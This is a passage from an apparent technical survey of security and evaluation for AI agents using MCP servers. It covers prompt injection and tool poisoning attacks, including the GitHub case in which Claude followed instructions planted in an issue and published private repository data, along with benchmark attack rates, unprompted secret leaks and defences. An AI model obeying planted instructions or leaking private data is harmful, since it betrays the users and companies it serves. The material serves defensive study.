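Most business agents can access private data, read text written by outsiders, and send data out. Companies often connect a server specifically to give the agent access to private data. Outsiders write much of what an agent reads, such as incoming mail, web pages and the comments on an order form. Data can also leave by less obvious routes than email. For example, if a tool fetches an image from a web address, the address itself can contain stolen data.

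Some servers, such as a mailbox, have all three capabilities, but the danger more often comes from combining tools. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public servers and confirmed in live tests that 1,062 tools had at least one of the three. Of these, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Only two could do all three, so someone reviewing the tools one at a time would find just two that could carry out a whole theft alone. Choosing one tool for each role, however, gives about 38 million combinations (487 × 406 × 190). Few of these will ever occur in one company, and the census covered only servers that users can download and run in one step.

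The argument also depends on the assumption that a model can't reliably tell data from instructions. The user's request, the tool descriptions and a customer's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Willison named attacks that exploit this *prompt injection*, after SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. A program can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent. Training can make a model less likely to follow the wrong text, so how much this assumption matters depends on how often models still fail.

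The three capabilities together make theft possible, but an attacker who wants to cause damage needs less. The attacker can get Marlow's invoice voided if the agent reads their text and is able to change invoices.

Reviewing servers one by one also becomes less adequate as their number grows. Data can flow from any service to any other, so *n* services have *n*(*n* − 1) possible flows, counting each direction separately. Four services have 12 and ten have 90, although ten services need only ten reviews. Most of these flows are harmless, and few tasks need many of them. The renewal uses only five of its 12, one for each arrow in its graph.

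### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can leak private information even when nobody is attacking it. Suppose Marlow's record contains the renewal price and a note, "go down to 4200 if they hesitate". An agent that copies too much of the record into its email reveals the company's negotiating position.

In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of copying. They planted fake keys and passwords in the files, databases and web pages behind eight servers, gave agents ordinary tasks, and searched the agents' later calls for the planted text. The main measure counts only tasks the agent could complete without copying the secrets, such as writing a report, and excludes those where the user asked for an exact copy of everything.

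Agents still copied secrets in 11.5% of these runs with GPT-5.2, 13.5% with GPT-5.4, 27.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 36.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 41.3% with MiniMax-M2.7. The rate varied even more by route than by model. Over all tasks, including those that required exact copying, GPT-5.4 copied secrets in 74% of runs that saved material from a web page, but in only 3% of runs that turned files into a document. An agent can leave a password column out of a database query, but a web page arrives as one block of text that the agent has to filter.

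Some of the copying was between folders on one server, so the rates aren't purely cross-server. The eight servers also didn't include email, which is the most likely way for data to leave in the renewal.

An agent can also reveal information that no single service contains. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for an expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant bill, the calendar shows a lunch, the contacts list identifies the guest as a recruiter at a competitor, and the search history includes a query about non-compete agreements. The agent concludes that the employee may be looking for a new job and includes this in a report to the employee's manager.

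To define such cases, let *O* be the set of results the agent receives and *S* a sensitive conclusion that the task doesn't require. The risk exists if no single result supports *S* but some combination does:

{*o*ᵢ} ⊬ *S* for every *o*ᵢ in *O*, and *M* ⊢ *S* for some *M* ⊆ *O* with |*M*| ≥ 2

Here ⊢ means "supports with high confidence", as judged by language models with human spot checks.

Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 such tasks with stored tool results and tested six models. On average, the models completed 98.0% of the tasks and revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. Even GPT-5.4, which revealed it least often, did so in 86.4%. The models revealed it in 79% of tasks when it depended on two results and in 93% when it depended on five. Turning on reasoning mode lowered the average disclosure rate for four of the models from 89.4% to 81.4%.

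These rates don't measure how often agents leak in practice, because every task contained a possible leak. The measure also counts any answer that states the conclusion, even if only the person it concerns would read it. Still, the models clearly weren't checking whether the task needed the conclusion.

Permissions can't easily stop an agent from combining data from several services to infer a protected fact, because the agent needs every source to do its job. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* compares this to an old database problem, where someone works out protected information by combining the answers to several harmless queries. It concludes that least privilege has to cover whole workflows and the facts an agent derives, but finds no settled method for doing this.

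### The GitHub case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) documents a well-known demonstration of prompt injection through ordinary content. The researchers set up a GitHub account with one public code repository and several private ones. Anyone can open an *issue*, such as a bug report, in a public GitHub repository. Acting as the attacker, the researchers opened an issue containing instructions for an agent. Then, acting as the owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues.

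Claude read the planted issue and followed its instructions. It collected information from the private repositories, including the fictional owner's salary and plan to move to South America, and published it in a *pull request* (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository.

GitHub's server had no bug, and all its tools were legitimate. Claude Desktop, the host, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking. Only one server was involved, but the public and private repositories functioned as separate services.

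Invariant Labs recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session and monitoring its calls continuously. The company sells tools for both, though the first recommendation makes sense regardless. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its server would check tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This check closes a common route for stolen credentials, but it probably wouldn't have stopped this leak, because a salary doesn't look like a credential.

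Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found similar flaws, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack. The vendors usually fixed them by closing the route through which data could leave. This is harder when a company combines services itself. For example, an email might contain instructions for the agent to copy data from the billing system into a calendar invitation to an outsider, and the email, billing and calendar vendors would each see one ordinary call.

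The attacker doesn't need to know which servers the company uses either. Zhao and colleagues point out that the attacker can plant text and rely on the agent to find suitable tools, so the planning skill that makes an agent useful also helps them.

### A hostile server

In *tool poisoning*, an attacker places misleading instructions in a tool's description or other metadata. The model reads descriptions before it calls any tool, so a poisoned tool can affect the model's behavior without running.

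Suppose the company adds a fifth server, a currency converter, to the renewal. The server's description contains a false rule about where to send business email. The agent follows the rule and sends Marlow's renewal to the wrong address through the trusted mail server. The mail server receives a valid call, and the currency server's log is empty.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of this attack. In one, the poisoned tool imitates a common function, and its description contains an instruction to do something harmful first. In another, the tool looks like a background process and sets a rule for using other tools. The third changes the arguments of a trusted tool, as in the email example. Each test placed one poisoned tool beside the real tools of one of 45 servers.

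Across 20 model configurations, the attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid runs on average, and in 72.8% with OpenAI's o1-mini. No model explicitly refused more than 3% of the time. Planted text from tests that hide it in tool results almost never worked when the researchers put it in tool descriptions instead. A model's resistance to one kind of attack may therefore be a poor predictor of its resistance to the other.

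A hostile server's developer can also change a tool after the user has approved it, which is called a *rug pull*. The company can protect itself by *pinning* the tool definitions, which means storing the approved version and blocking the tool if a later version differs. According to Dhamsania, Microsoft recommends a registry that does this.

Pinning a tool's description catches changes to the description but not to the tool's behaviour. A tool with a harmless description can still return a fake error message containing instructions to take some other action, or text made to look like a message from the user.

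### How often attacks succeed

Three other benchmarks cover a wider range of attacks. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran 2,000 attacks in 12 categories using real tools. The agent always had the malicious tools and two servers for working with files and the computer. Many tests also included other harmless tools. The attacks succeeded 40.4% of the time on average.

That average is a poor guide to GPT-5's results, which varied widely by type of attack. False error messages fooled it in 1% of tests and messages posing as the user in 0.3%, but instructions in tool descriptions worked in 49%. When a tool requested information it didn't need, GPT-5 supplied it in 99% of tests. The benchmark's example of such information is the model's name, which would do much less harm if leaked than a customer list.

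*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adapted 245 tasks that run on real servers, some requiring more than one, and paired each task with one attack. The attacks succeeded between 29.8% of the time with Qwen3-235B and 48.2% with o4-mini. Attacks on the host succeeded 82% of the time, but they require an attacker who has already compromised the host. Poisoned descriptions that redirected the agent to a different tool succeeded in 71% of tests, while other kinds of poisoned descriptions averaged 19%.

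The most recent test is from November 2026. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, connected agents to one trusted server and one hostile one. They combined 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 setups, mostly *frameworks*, which are software libraries for building agents. Here is how the four benchmarks compare:

| Benchmark | Servers in a test | Models or configurations | Average attack success | Range by model |
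|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, MCPTox | One trusted, plus a poisoned tool | 20 | 36.5% | Up to 72.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, MSB | Two basic servers, plus malicious tools | 10 | 40.4% | 19.7–60.9% |
| Zong and colleagues, MCP-SafetyBench | One or several real servers | 13 | 39.9% | 29.8–48.2% |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | One trusted, one hostile | 18 | 22.9% | 0.4–49.7% |

The averages aren't directly comparable, because each benchmark has its own attacks and definition of success. MCPTox counts a harmful call as soon as the model writes it. Shaikh and Montaruli ran the tools and checked what reached the attacker. In 65% of their successful attacks, the agent only made the call the attacker wanted. In 23% it contacted the attacker's server, and in 12% the secret arrived. Confirmed theft therefore occurred in about 2.8% of all runs.

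The choice of framework made little difference. Attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time in nine of the 12 setups, and the researchers found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in any of them. Two did better by accident. For example, Pydantic AI rejects duplicate tool names, which blocked some attacks and lowered their success rate to 16.6%. The researchers made five reports to four vendors, who rejected them all.

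These tests mostly use a fixed arrangement of servers, so they don't show how the risk grows as a company connects more. Dhamsania gives a figure of 78.3% for agents with five servers. The figure comes from a vendor's blog and is attributed to the security group Unit 42, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was designed.

### Will stronger models resist?

The latest results give some support to the view that prompt injection is a temporary weakness and that better models will learn to ignore planted instructions. In Shaikh and Montaruli's test, attacks succeeded in 0.4% of runs with Claude Fable 5 and 1.5% with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 49.7% with Amazon's Nova Pro. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. In MCPTox, a year earlier, the highest refusal rate was below 3%, from an older Claude model.

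But general ability doesn't seem to be the cause. In the 2025 benchmarks, more capable models were often easier to attack, apparently because they were better at following instructions and using tools. Across the 13 models in MCP-SafetyBench, task completion and attack resistance had a correlation of −0.57. *INFUSE* (2026) found no consistent trend. Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of tests with GPT-5, 12.6% with the later GPT-5.4, and 8.4% with the small GPT-5-Nano.

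Progress also depends on the kind of attack. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), a study of tools that websites offer to agents, compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Against the newer models, attacks that relied on the wording of a description succeeded up to 18 percentage points less often, but attacks that exploited weaknesses in the protocol still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time.

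Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes explicitly identified a prompt injection and then carried it out anyway. A model that resists an attack may still fail at its job. In INFUSE, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in only 8.4% of tests, but its score for useful work fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when planted text was present.

The low rates for the best Claude models probably reflect specific training, and they matter. At 0.4%, though, an attacker who can send many emails still has a chance. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, 100 attempts would give

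1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

The real figure could be lower, because a model that resists a message once will probably resist it again. It could also be higher, because the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker can study what fails and adjust. Willison similarly argues that stopping 95% of attacks, as some products promise to do, would be a failing grade in web security.

Resistance to injection also does nothing for leaks without an attacker, because there is no planted instruction to resist.

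### Vetting servers and separating sessions

Vetting can keep out some hostile servers. Shaikh and Montaruli followed published recommendations to build a scanner that searches tool descriptions for suspicious patterns. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Some attacks don't appear in the description, so such a scanner can only be a first filter. Vetting would not have helped in the GitHub case, because the server was trustworthy.

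Separation works better against theft because it removes one of the three capabilities. An agent that reads outside mail but has no private data and cannot send anything has nothing to steal. Willison thinks people who mix tools themselves can stay safe only by avoiding combining all three.

Limiting each session to one repository is workable for many programming tasks, but limiting each session to one service would make the renewal impossible. A compromise is to divide the task between two sessions. The first reads the incoming mail, has no other tools and can return only a purchase order number in a fixed format. The second creates the invoice and never sees the mail. An attacker could still supply a false number, but couldn't redirect the agent. The company would also lose some of the agent's judgement, because a message asking to postpone the renewal until March wouldn't fit the format.

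### Tracking the flow of information

The monitor by Hossain and colleagues, which tracks where each file came from, is a form of *information-flow control*: it labels data and checks the labels before the data goes anywhere. Labels can also state who may read a value. Suppose each value *x* has a set *R*(*x*) of permitted readers. If the agent combines several values into a new one, *z*, then only people who may read all of them may read *z*:

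*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*₁) ∩ *R*(*x*₂) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*x*ₖ)

Marlow may read the invoice number and the time of the call, so the agent can send Marlow an email built from those two values. If the agent adds the internal note about accepting 4200, Marlow is no longer in the intersection of permitted readers, and the software blocks the email.

With an ordinary agent, this rule blocks far too much. Everything in the model's context can influence what it writes next, so once the agent has read the note, every later email would count as derived from it. Two designs avoid this by keeping some data away from the planning model.

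In Google DeepMind's CaMeL, one model writes a program using only the user's request. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks each call against the rules before making it. A planted instruction can change a value but can't add a step to the plan. Microsoft's FIDES labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is, and can store untrusted results in variables that the planning model doesn't read. Willison calls CaMeL a promising direction, but notes that such designs help people who build applications, not users who connect tools themselves.

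Like any plan written in advance, though, these designs can't respond to text that the planning model doesn't read, such as Marlow's note about purchase order numbers.

*PrivacyFlow* (2026) reviews a plan's data flows before the agent starts. If a flow would reveal too much, the system revises the plan to send something less precise, such as "unavailable on Tuesday" instead of the reason. The review only guides the agent, and the paper leaves strict blocking as a possible extension.

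Li and colleagues tested a simpler guard in MCPHunt, which removes known secrets at the moment the agent tries to write them somewhere. They ran it with one model on the riskiest route, from web pages to local storage. The table compares its effect with that of other measures:

| Measure | Test | Attacks or leaks, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that blocks risky calls | Zhang and colleagues, average of 10 models | 40.4% → 28.7% | 56.5% → 48.9% |
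| Guard that removes secrets | Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.5% → 51.3% | 76.9% → 79.5% |
| Detailed written rules about secrets | Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 13.9% → 0.3% | About 80% both times |
| Instruction to include only what the task needs | Qiao and colleagues, four models with reasoning on | 81.4% → 69.8% | 97.9% → 94.2% |
| Extra training on safe answers | Qiao and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | 78.4% → 64.8% | 98.8% → 97.4% |

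The detector is the clearest example of a protection that makes agents less useful. Zhang and colleagues combine usefulness and security into one score by multiplying the share of tasks completed by the share of attacks resisted. The detector raised the average score slightly, from 33.7% to 34.9%, but lowered GPT-5's from 53.0% to 46.7%, because GPT-5 completed far fewer tasks with it and resisted only a few more attacks.

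The guard had no clear downside, but with only 39 pairs of runs, a real one could have gone unnoticed. It also checks only for known secrets, so it would miss a negotiating position.

In a comparison that included tasks requiring exact copies, the same detailed written rules reduced copying by 92% for GPT-5.4, 75% for DeepSeek and 47% for MiniMax. A brief privacy reminder had almost no effect on DeepSeek or MiniMax. Instructions are even less effective against attackers. In MCP-SafetyBench, a safety prompt lowered attack success only from 39.9% to 38.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The prompt helped against credential theft and harmful code, but agents became more likely to fall for malicious tools that resembled trusted ones.

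### Asking the user

The host can also ask the user before sending data from one service to another. Approval fatigue is a risk here too, so fixed rules should handle the routine cases and the user should be asked about only the few that remain.

For the renewal, the host could allow the five flows the task needs and block the other seven. It could also let the agent send email only to the contact address in Marlow's record, and ask Ines about any other recipient. That would stop the poisoned currency tool from redirecting the email and a planted message from getting the customer list sent to a stranger. It wouldn't keep the note about 4200 out of an email to Marlow, so Ines should still read the draft before it goes out.

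## What evaluations count as a failure

Suppose the agent finishes the Marlow renewal, but the billing system's first reply gets lost and the agent creates the invoice again. Marlow receives an email with a valid invoice number and the right time for the call, and Ines gets a summary with the same details, but the billing system now holds two invoices for 4800. Several common scoring methods would count this run as a success.

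### Four ways to score the same run

A *reference path* is a list of calls, written in advance, that solves the task. The path for the renewal has four calls and the agent made five, so the run fails if the scorer requires an exact match. It passes if the scorer checks that the four calls appear in order and ignores extra ones. Exact matching catches the duplicate, but it would also fail an agent that harmlessly read the customer record twice, or one that booked the call before creating the invoice.

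A judge model can grade the run instead. If it reads only the request and the closing message, it will find no sign of a second invoice. The full transcript contains two calls to `create_invoice`, but the first has no reply, so the judge would have to infer that the first call might have worked anyway.

*Claims-based scoring* splits the correct answer into separate facts and checks the agent's final answer for each one. The renewal passes because the invoice number, the price and the time are all correct. *MCP-Atlas* uses this method and passes a run with duplicate calls if its answer satisfies the claims.

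*End-state grading* checks the data a run leaves in the services. The checks in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* confirm only that the requested record exists, so a run that also creates a second one still passes. *Agent-Diff* (2026) compares the records before and after the run. Each requirement has an expected count, and any other addition, deletion or change fails the task. The renewal would fail under this method because it created two new invoices instead of one.

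| Scoring method | Result for the renewal |
|---|---|
| Reference path, exact match | Fail |
| Reference path, extra calls allowed | Pass |
| Judge model that reads the closing message | Pass |
| Judge model that reads the transcript | Uncertain |
| Claims in the answer | Pass |
| End state, requested records only | Pass |
| End state, including unrequested changes | Fail |

In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) report a real run much like this one. In one of their benchmark's 555 simulated customer-management tasks, an agent put the same $15.50 checkout through twice. The agent's reply, its actions and their order all passed. Only the check on the final data caught the mistake, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

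For four of the tested systems, grading only the reply gave success rates 10.5 to 11 points higher than applying every check. That gap includes all kinds of failure, not just duplicates. It also somewhat overstates the case for stricter grading, because reply-only grading automatically passes any task that has no check on the reply.

End-state grading also has limitations. Shepard and Salimans deliberately ignore how an agent in AutomationBench reaches its result, so an agent isn't penalized for attempting a forbidden action that is refused. Banerjee and colleagues fail a run for such an attempt even when the tool rejects it. A strict test can also fail good work. Anthropic describes an agent that found a better solution for the user but failed the test as written.

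### Scoring by effects

DynamicMCPBench uses a method between matching a reference path and checking an end state. An agent solves each task on live servers, and a second model then reduces the successful run to *checkpoints*, which are effects that any correct run should produce. One task is to compare Apple, Microsoft and Google, including a year of share prices. The original agent got the prices with a tool called `download`, but an agent that gets them with `get_price_history` also passes the checkpoint.

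A task can also set the order of effects that depend on each other and list *minefields*, which are forbidden effects that fail the run outright. Extra calls are allowed, so the duplicate invoice would pass unless the task listed a second invoice as a minefield.

Kamiński and colleagues avoid grading the final answer because live data changes. When they repeated 246 recorded runs, only 33% of the calls that completed returned the same result as before. Reference answers can also be wrong from the start. In their review, human annotators judged the reference answer fully correct only 79% of the time.

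The annotators also checked the automatic verdicts for one model. They confirmed 95% of the passes, but would have passed 230 of the 461 runs that the scorer marked as failures. One likely reason is that the benchmark replays recorded replies, so a call the original agent never made returns an error. An agent that took Marlow's price from last year's invoice instead of the customer record could fail for this reason alone. The benchmark's scores are therefore better read as lower bounds.

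### MCP-Atlas

*MCP-Atlas* has 1,000 tasks on 36 real servers with 220 tools, and the vast majority of tasks need at least two servers. A task typically takes three to six tool calls, and in about a third of tasks a later call depends on the result of an earlier one. The agent chooses from 10 to 25 tools, including 5 to 10 distractors. Half of the tasks are public.

Gemini 2.5 Pro judges each claim and gives it 1, 0.5 or 0. The task's *coverage* is the average, and the agent passes at 75%. Suppose a question about the renewal had four claims: the price, the invoice number, the time of the call and the recipient. If the agent got only the invoice number wrong, its coverage would be

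(1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 75%

and it would pass. With the threshold at 85%, the best model in the original paper would have scored 53.8% instead of 62.3%, though the ranking of the models would hardly have changed. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 78% of the time.

All the tasks are read-only because they run on real services, where the researchers didn't want agents to change anything. An agent in such a test could look up Marlow's price but couldn't bill anyone.

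The 62.3% came from Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026. In late October, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led the leaderboard run by Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, with 88.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 85.8%. The margins of error are about two points, so the order of these three is uncertain.

Part of the rise comes from changes to the test. In April, Scale upgraded the judge, added retries for temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a budget of 100 tool calls. When it scored the models again, Claude Opus 4.5 went from 62.3% to 69.8% and Gemini 3 Pro from 54.1% to 70.3%, which put Gemini slightly ahead. OpenAI's o3 Pro gained less than a point. Newer models account for about 18 points of the improvement, measured from Gemini's new score.

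Scores from other sources are harder to compare. LLM Reference's page on *MCP-Atlas* includes results that labs reported themselves, the highest being Meta's 89.2%. Some labs use a different judge or only the public tasks. Moonshot did both for its Kimi K3 model and reported 84.2%, while Scale AI measured 82.3%. Scale AI also compared 20 models and found that 19 scored higher on the public half than on the full set. The public half is probably a little easier. Training on the public tasks could explain the gap for newer models, but not for o3 Pro, which is older than the benchmark and had one of the larger gaps.

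The original paper also sorted failed tasks by their main cause:

| Main cause | Average share of failures |
|---|---|
| No tools called | 36.0% |
| Partial completion | 25.8% |
| Wrong parameters | 14.2% |
| Wrong conclusion from correct tool use | 8.5% |
| Missing tool calls | 6.5% |
| Flawed reasoning and other logical errors | 4.5% |
| Skipped steps | 3.0% |
| Misunderstood task | 1.5% |

These shares are averages over 13 models from 2025 and earlier, and the weakest, which passed 3.4% of tasks, counts as much as the strongest. Scale's leaderboard still shows the same figures. Even in January, the causes of failure varied with ability. Misusing tools or not calling them caused 68.5% of failures for the weakest model and 47.5% for the strongest, while stopping early or misunderstanding the task caused 22.5% and 36.0%. If that trend has continued, the current leading models fail mainly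 by leaving work unfinished.

### Seven failure modes in LiveMCP-101

In *LiveMCP-101*, Yin, Shen and colleagues (2025) divide failures more finely. They wrote 101 tasks for 41 servers, and the reference plans average 5.4 calls. Because the data is live, they run two agents at the same time, one following a human-checked plan and the other working without it. A judge model compares their results on a five-point scale, and only the top mark counts as a success. Running two agents suits lookups better than writes, because in the renewal both would bill Marlow.

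GPT-5 did best, with 58.4% overall and 39.0% on the hardest tasks. The failures fell into seven modes. The last column of the table below gives the nearest category in *MCP-Atlas*, though the match is often loose.

| Failure mode | How it might look in the renewal | Nearest MCP-Atlas category |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a requirement | The agent overlooks the booking | Partial completion |
| Overconfident self-solving | It guesses the price instead of reading the record | No tools called, or missing calls |
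| Unproductive thinking | It keeps planning the booking but never makes it | No tools called, or missing calls |
| Wrong tool selection | It looks for the billing account in the calendar | No separate category |
| Syntactic error | It puts the due date in a field that doesn't exist | Wrong parameters |
| Semantic error | It bills a different company called Marlow | Wrong parameters |
| Output parsing error | It misreads the invoice number in the reply | Wrong conclusion |

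### Where the categories disagree

The two papers define failure to use a tool differently. Yin and colleagues check each requirement separately, so an agent can make ten good calls and still fail by guessing the price. In *MCP-Atlas*, "no tools called" means that the agent made no calls during the entire run. *MCP-Atlas* also describes wrong tool selection as the most common tool-usage failure, but its detailed breakdown has no category for it, so the paper's own example, a failed search for campaign data in the memory server, is hard to classify.

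The shares for wrong arguments differ even more. *MCP-Atlas* puts them at 14.2% of failures. In LiveMCP-101, strong models made semantic errors in 16% to 25% of all runs. GPT-5 failed about 42% of its runs, so even a 16% rate would be nearly 40% of its failures. LiveMCP-101's broader definition probably explains some of the difference, because it counts a badly worded search query as a semantic error. The older *MCP-Atlas* average also includes many runs that ended before the agent filled in an argument.

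*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces a third benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, with 507 business tasks involving simulated customers and employees. Its "tool usage" category covers agents that don't recover from a tool error, a failed lookup or an unmet precondition. This category accounted for 79.9% of failures on average and 96.4% for Claude Opus 5. In *MCP-Atlas*, the tool-usage share was lowest for the strongest model, but the category there is mostly about making the right call rather than recovering after a call goes wrong, so the figures don't contradict each other.

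The duplicate invoice could belong to two Thinkingbox categories. The agent handled a lost reply badly, which is a tool-usage failure, and it left the wrong data behind, which is a "wrong state update". Each failure gets only one label, so the total for each category depends on which rule comes first. The duplicate couldn't occur in *MCP-Atlas*, because its agents can't create anything.

These differences affect what a developer would try to fix. The *MCP-Atlas* shares would lead them to prompt agents to use their tools, the LiveMCP-101 shares to check arguments, and the Thinkingbox results to work on error recovery. The Thinkingbox results are probably the best guide for a current model that has to change business records, because they come from newer models doing that kind of work.

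### One success or every time

Most of the scores above are *pass@1*, the share of single attempts that succeed. *Pass^k* is the share of tasks on which all *k* attempts succeed, and *pass@k* is the share on which at least one does. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, then

pass^k = *p*ᵏ and pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.8 and three attempts, pass^3 is 51% and pass@3 is 99%.

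As in DynamicMCPBench, successes tend to cluster on the easier tasks, so the real numbers are usually closer together. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and succeeds half the time on the other 40. Its pass@1 is still 80%, but its pass^3 is

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5³ = 65%

and its pass@3 is 95%.

Thinkingbox-Bench gave each model 20 attempts at every task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. Kimi K3 succeeded in 57.4% of attempts but solved only 17.6% of tasks all 20 times, so the gap between the two models grew from about 9 points to about 30 when every attempt had to succeed. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of tasks at least once, but only 10.9% every time.

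The drop is smaller over fewer attempts. In CRM-Agent-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% over three rounds and succeeded in all three on 78.2% of tasks.

Pass@k is useful when someone can test several attempts and discard the bad ones, as programmers often can with code. It is much less useful for the renewal, because each failed attempt may leave an invoice behind. Pass^k is closer to what the company needs, but it measures repeated attempts at one task from the same starting point, while a company renewing 20 different contracts may have some hard cases. If the contracts varied as much as the Thinkingbox tasks and Opus 5 had an independent 66.5% chance of renewing each correctly, it would get all 20 right about 0.03% of the time, far below its pass^20 of 47.5%.

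### What the tests leave out

*MCP-Atlas* doesn't test writes, and most DynamicMCPBench tasks only read data. Other tests from 2026, including AutomationBench, *Agent-Diff*, CRM-Agent-Bench and Thinkingbox-Bench, have largely filled this gap. Thinkingbox-Bench is the closest to the renewal. It simulates five businesses, each with between 3 and 18 backend systems. The average task takes 4 to 9 actions, and a run fails if the agent creates an extra record. But the largest business has only 231 rows of data, so finding the right Marlow is easier than it would be in a real customer database.

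Existing benchmarks only partly test how agents handle restricted access. In CRM-Agent-Bench, 165 tasks forbid certain actions, arguments or changes to data. Agents broke none of these rules in 91.2% of runs, but completed the whole task in only 66.8%. In some runs, they may have broken no rules because they did not act. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) also tests company rules, such as which data is confidential. In most of its tasks, the test software blocks every change, reports to the agent that nothing has changed, and records the attempt. Code then checks the agent's answer and every attempted change. These tests mainly measure whether agents follow rules. They reveal less about how well agents plan when services grant different levels of access, for example when the calendar is read-only and the other three services allow everything the task needs.

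Changes made by other people during a run are a bigger gap. In Thinkingbox-Bench, only the agent can change data. Li and colleagues note that an older test, τ²-bench, lets the user act in the same system, but that user is working with the agent on the task. This differs from a salesperson raising Marlow's price while the agent is preparing the invoice, because the agent gets no warning. Benchmarks that replay recorded replies can't easily include such changes, since the replies stay the same when the data changes.

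Tests also differ in whether the agent can ask questions. *MCP-Atlas* gives the agent one request and no chance to ask for clarification. Kamiński and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can fail in DynamicMCPBench for asking a sensible question. Thinkingbox-Bench handles this better because its simulated users hold back some facts until the agent asks for them. An agent that guesses Marlow's purchase order number would therefore do worse than one that checks.

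None of these benchmarks tests work that takes days. CRM-Agent-Bench stops a run after 30 turns or 20 minutes, and LiveMCP-101 after 30 rounds. Toolathlon's tasks require many steps, which is a different difficulty from waiting. Raising the limits wouldn't necessarily help. In LiveMCP-101, success rose as the limit increased from 15 rounds to about 25, even though no reference plan needed more than 15 calls, but it levelled off after that. To test a renewal that waits over a weekend for a manager's approval, a benchmark would have to let time pass inside the services, so that tokens expire, idempotency keys lapse and somebody else takes the slot on Tuesday at ten.
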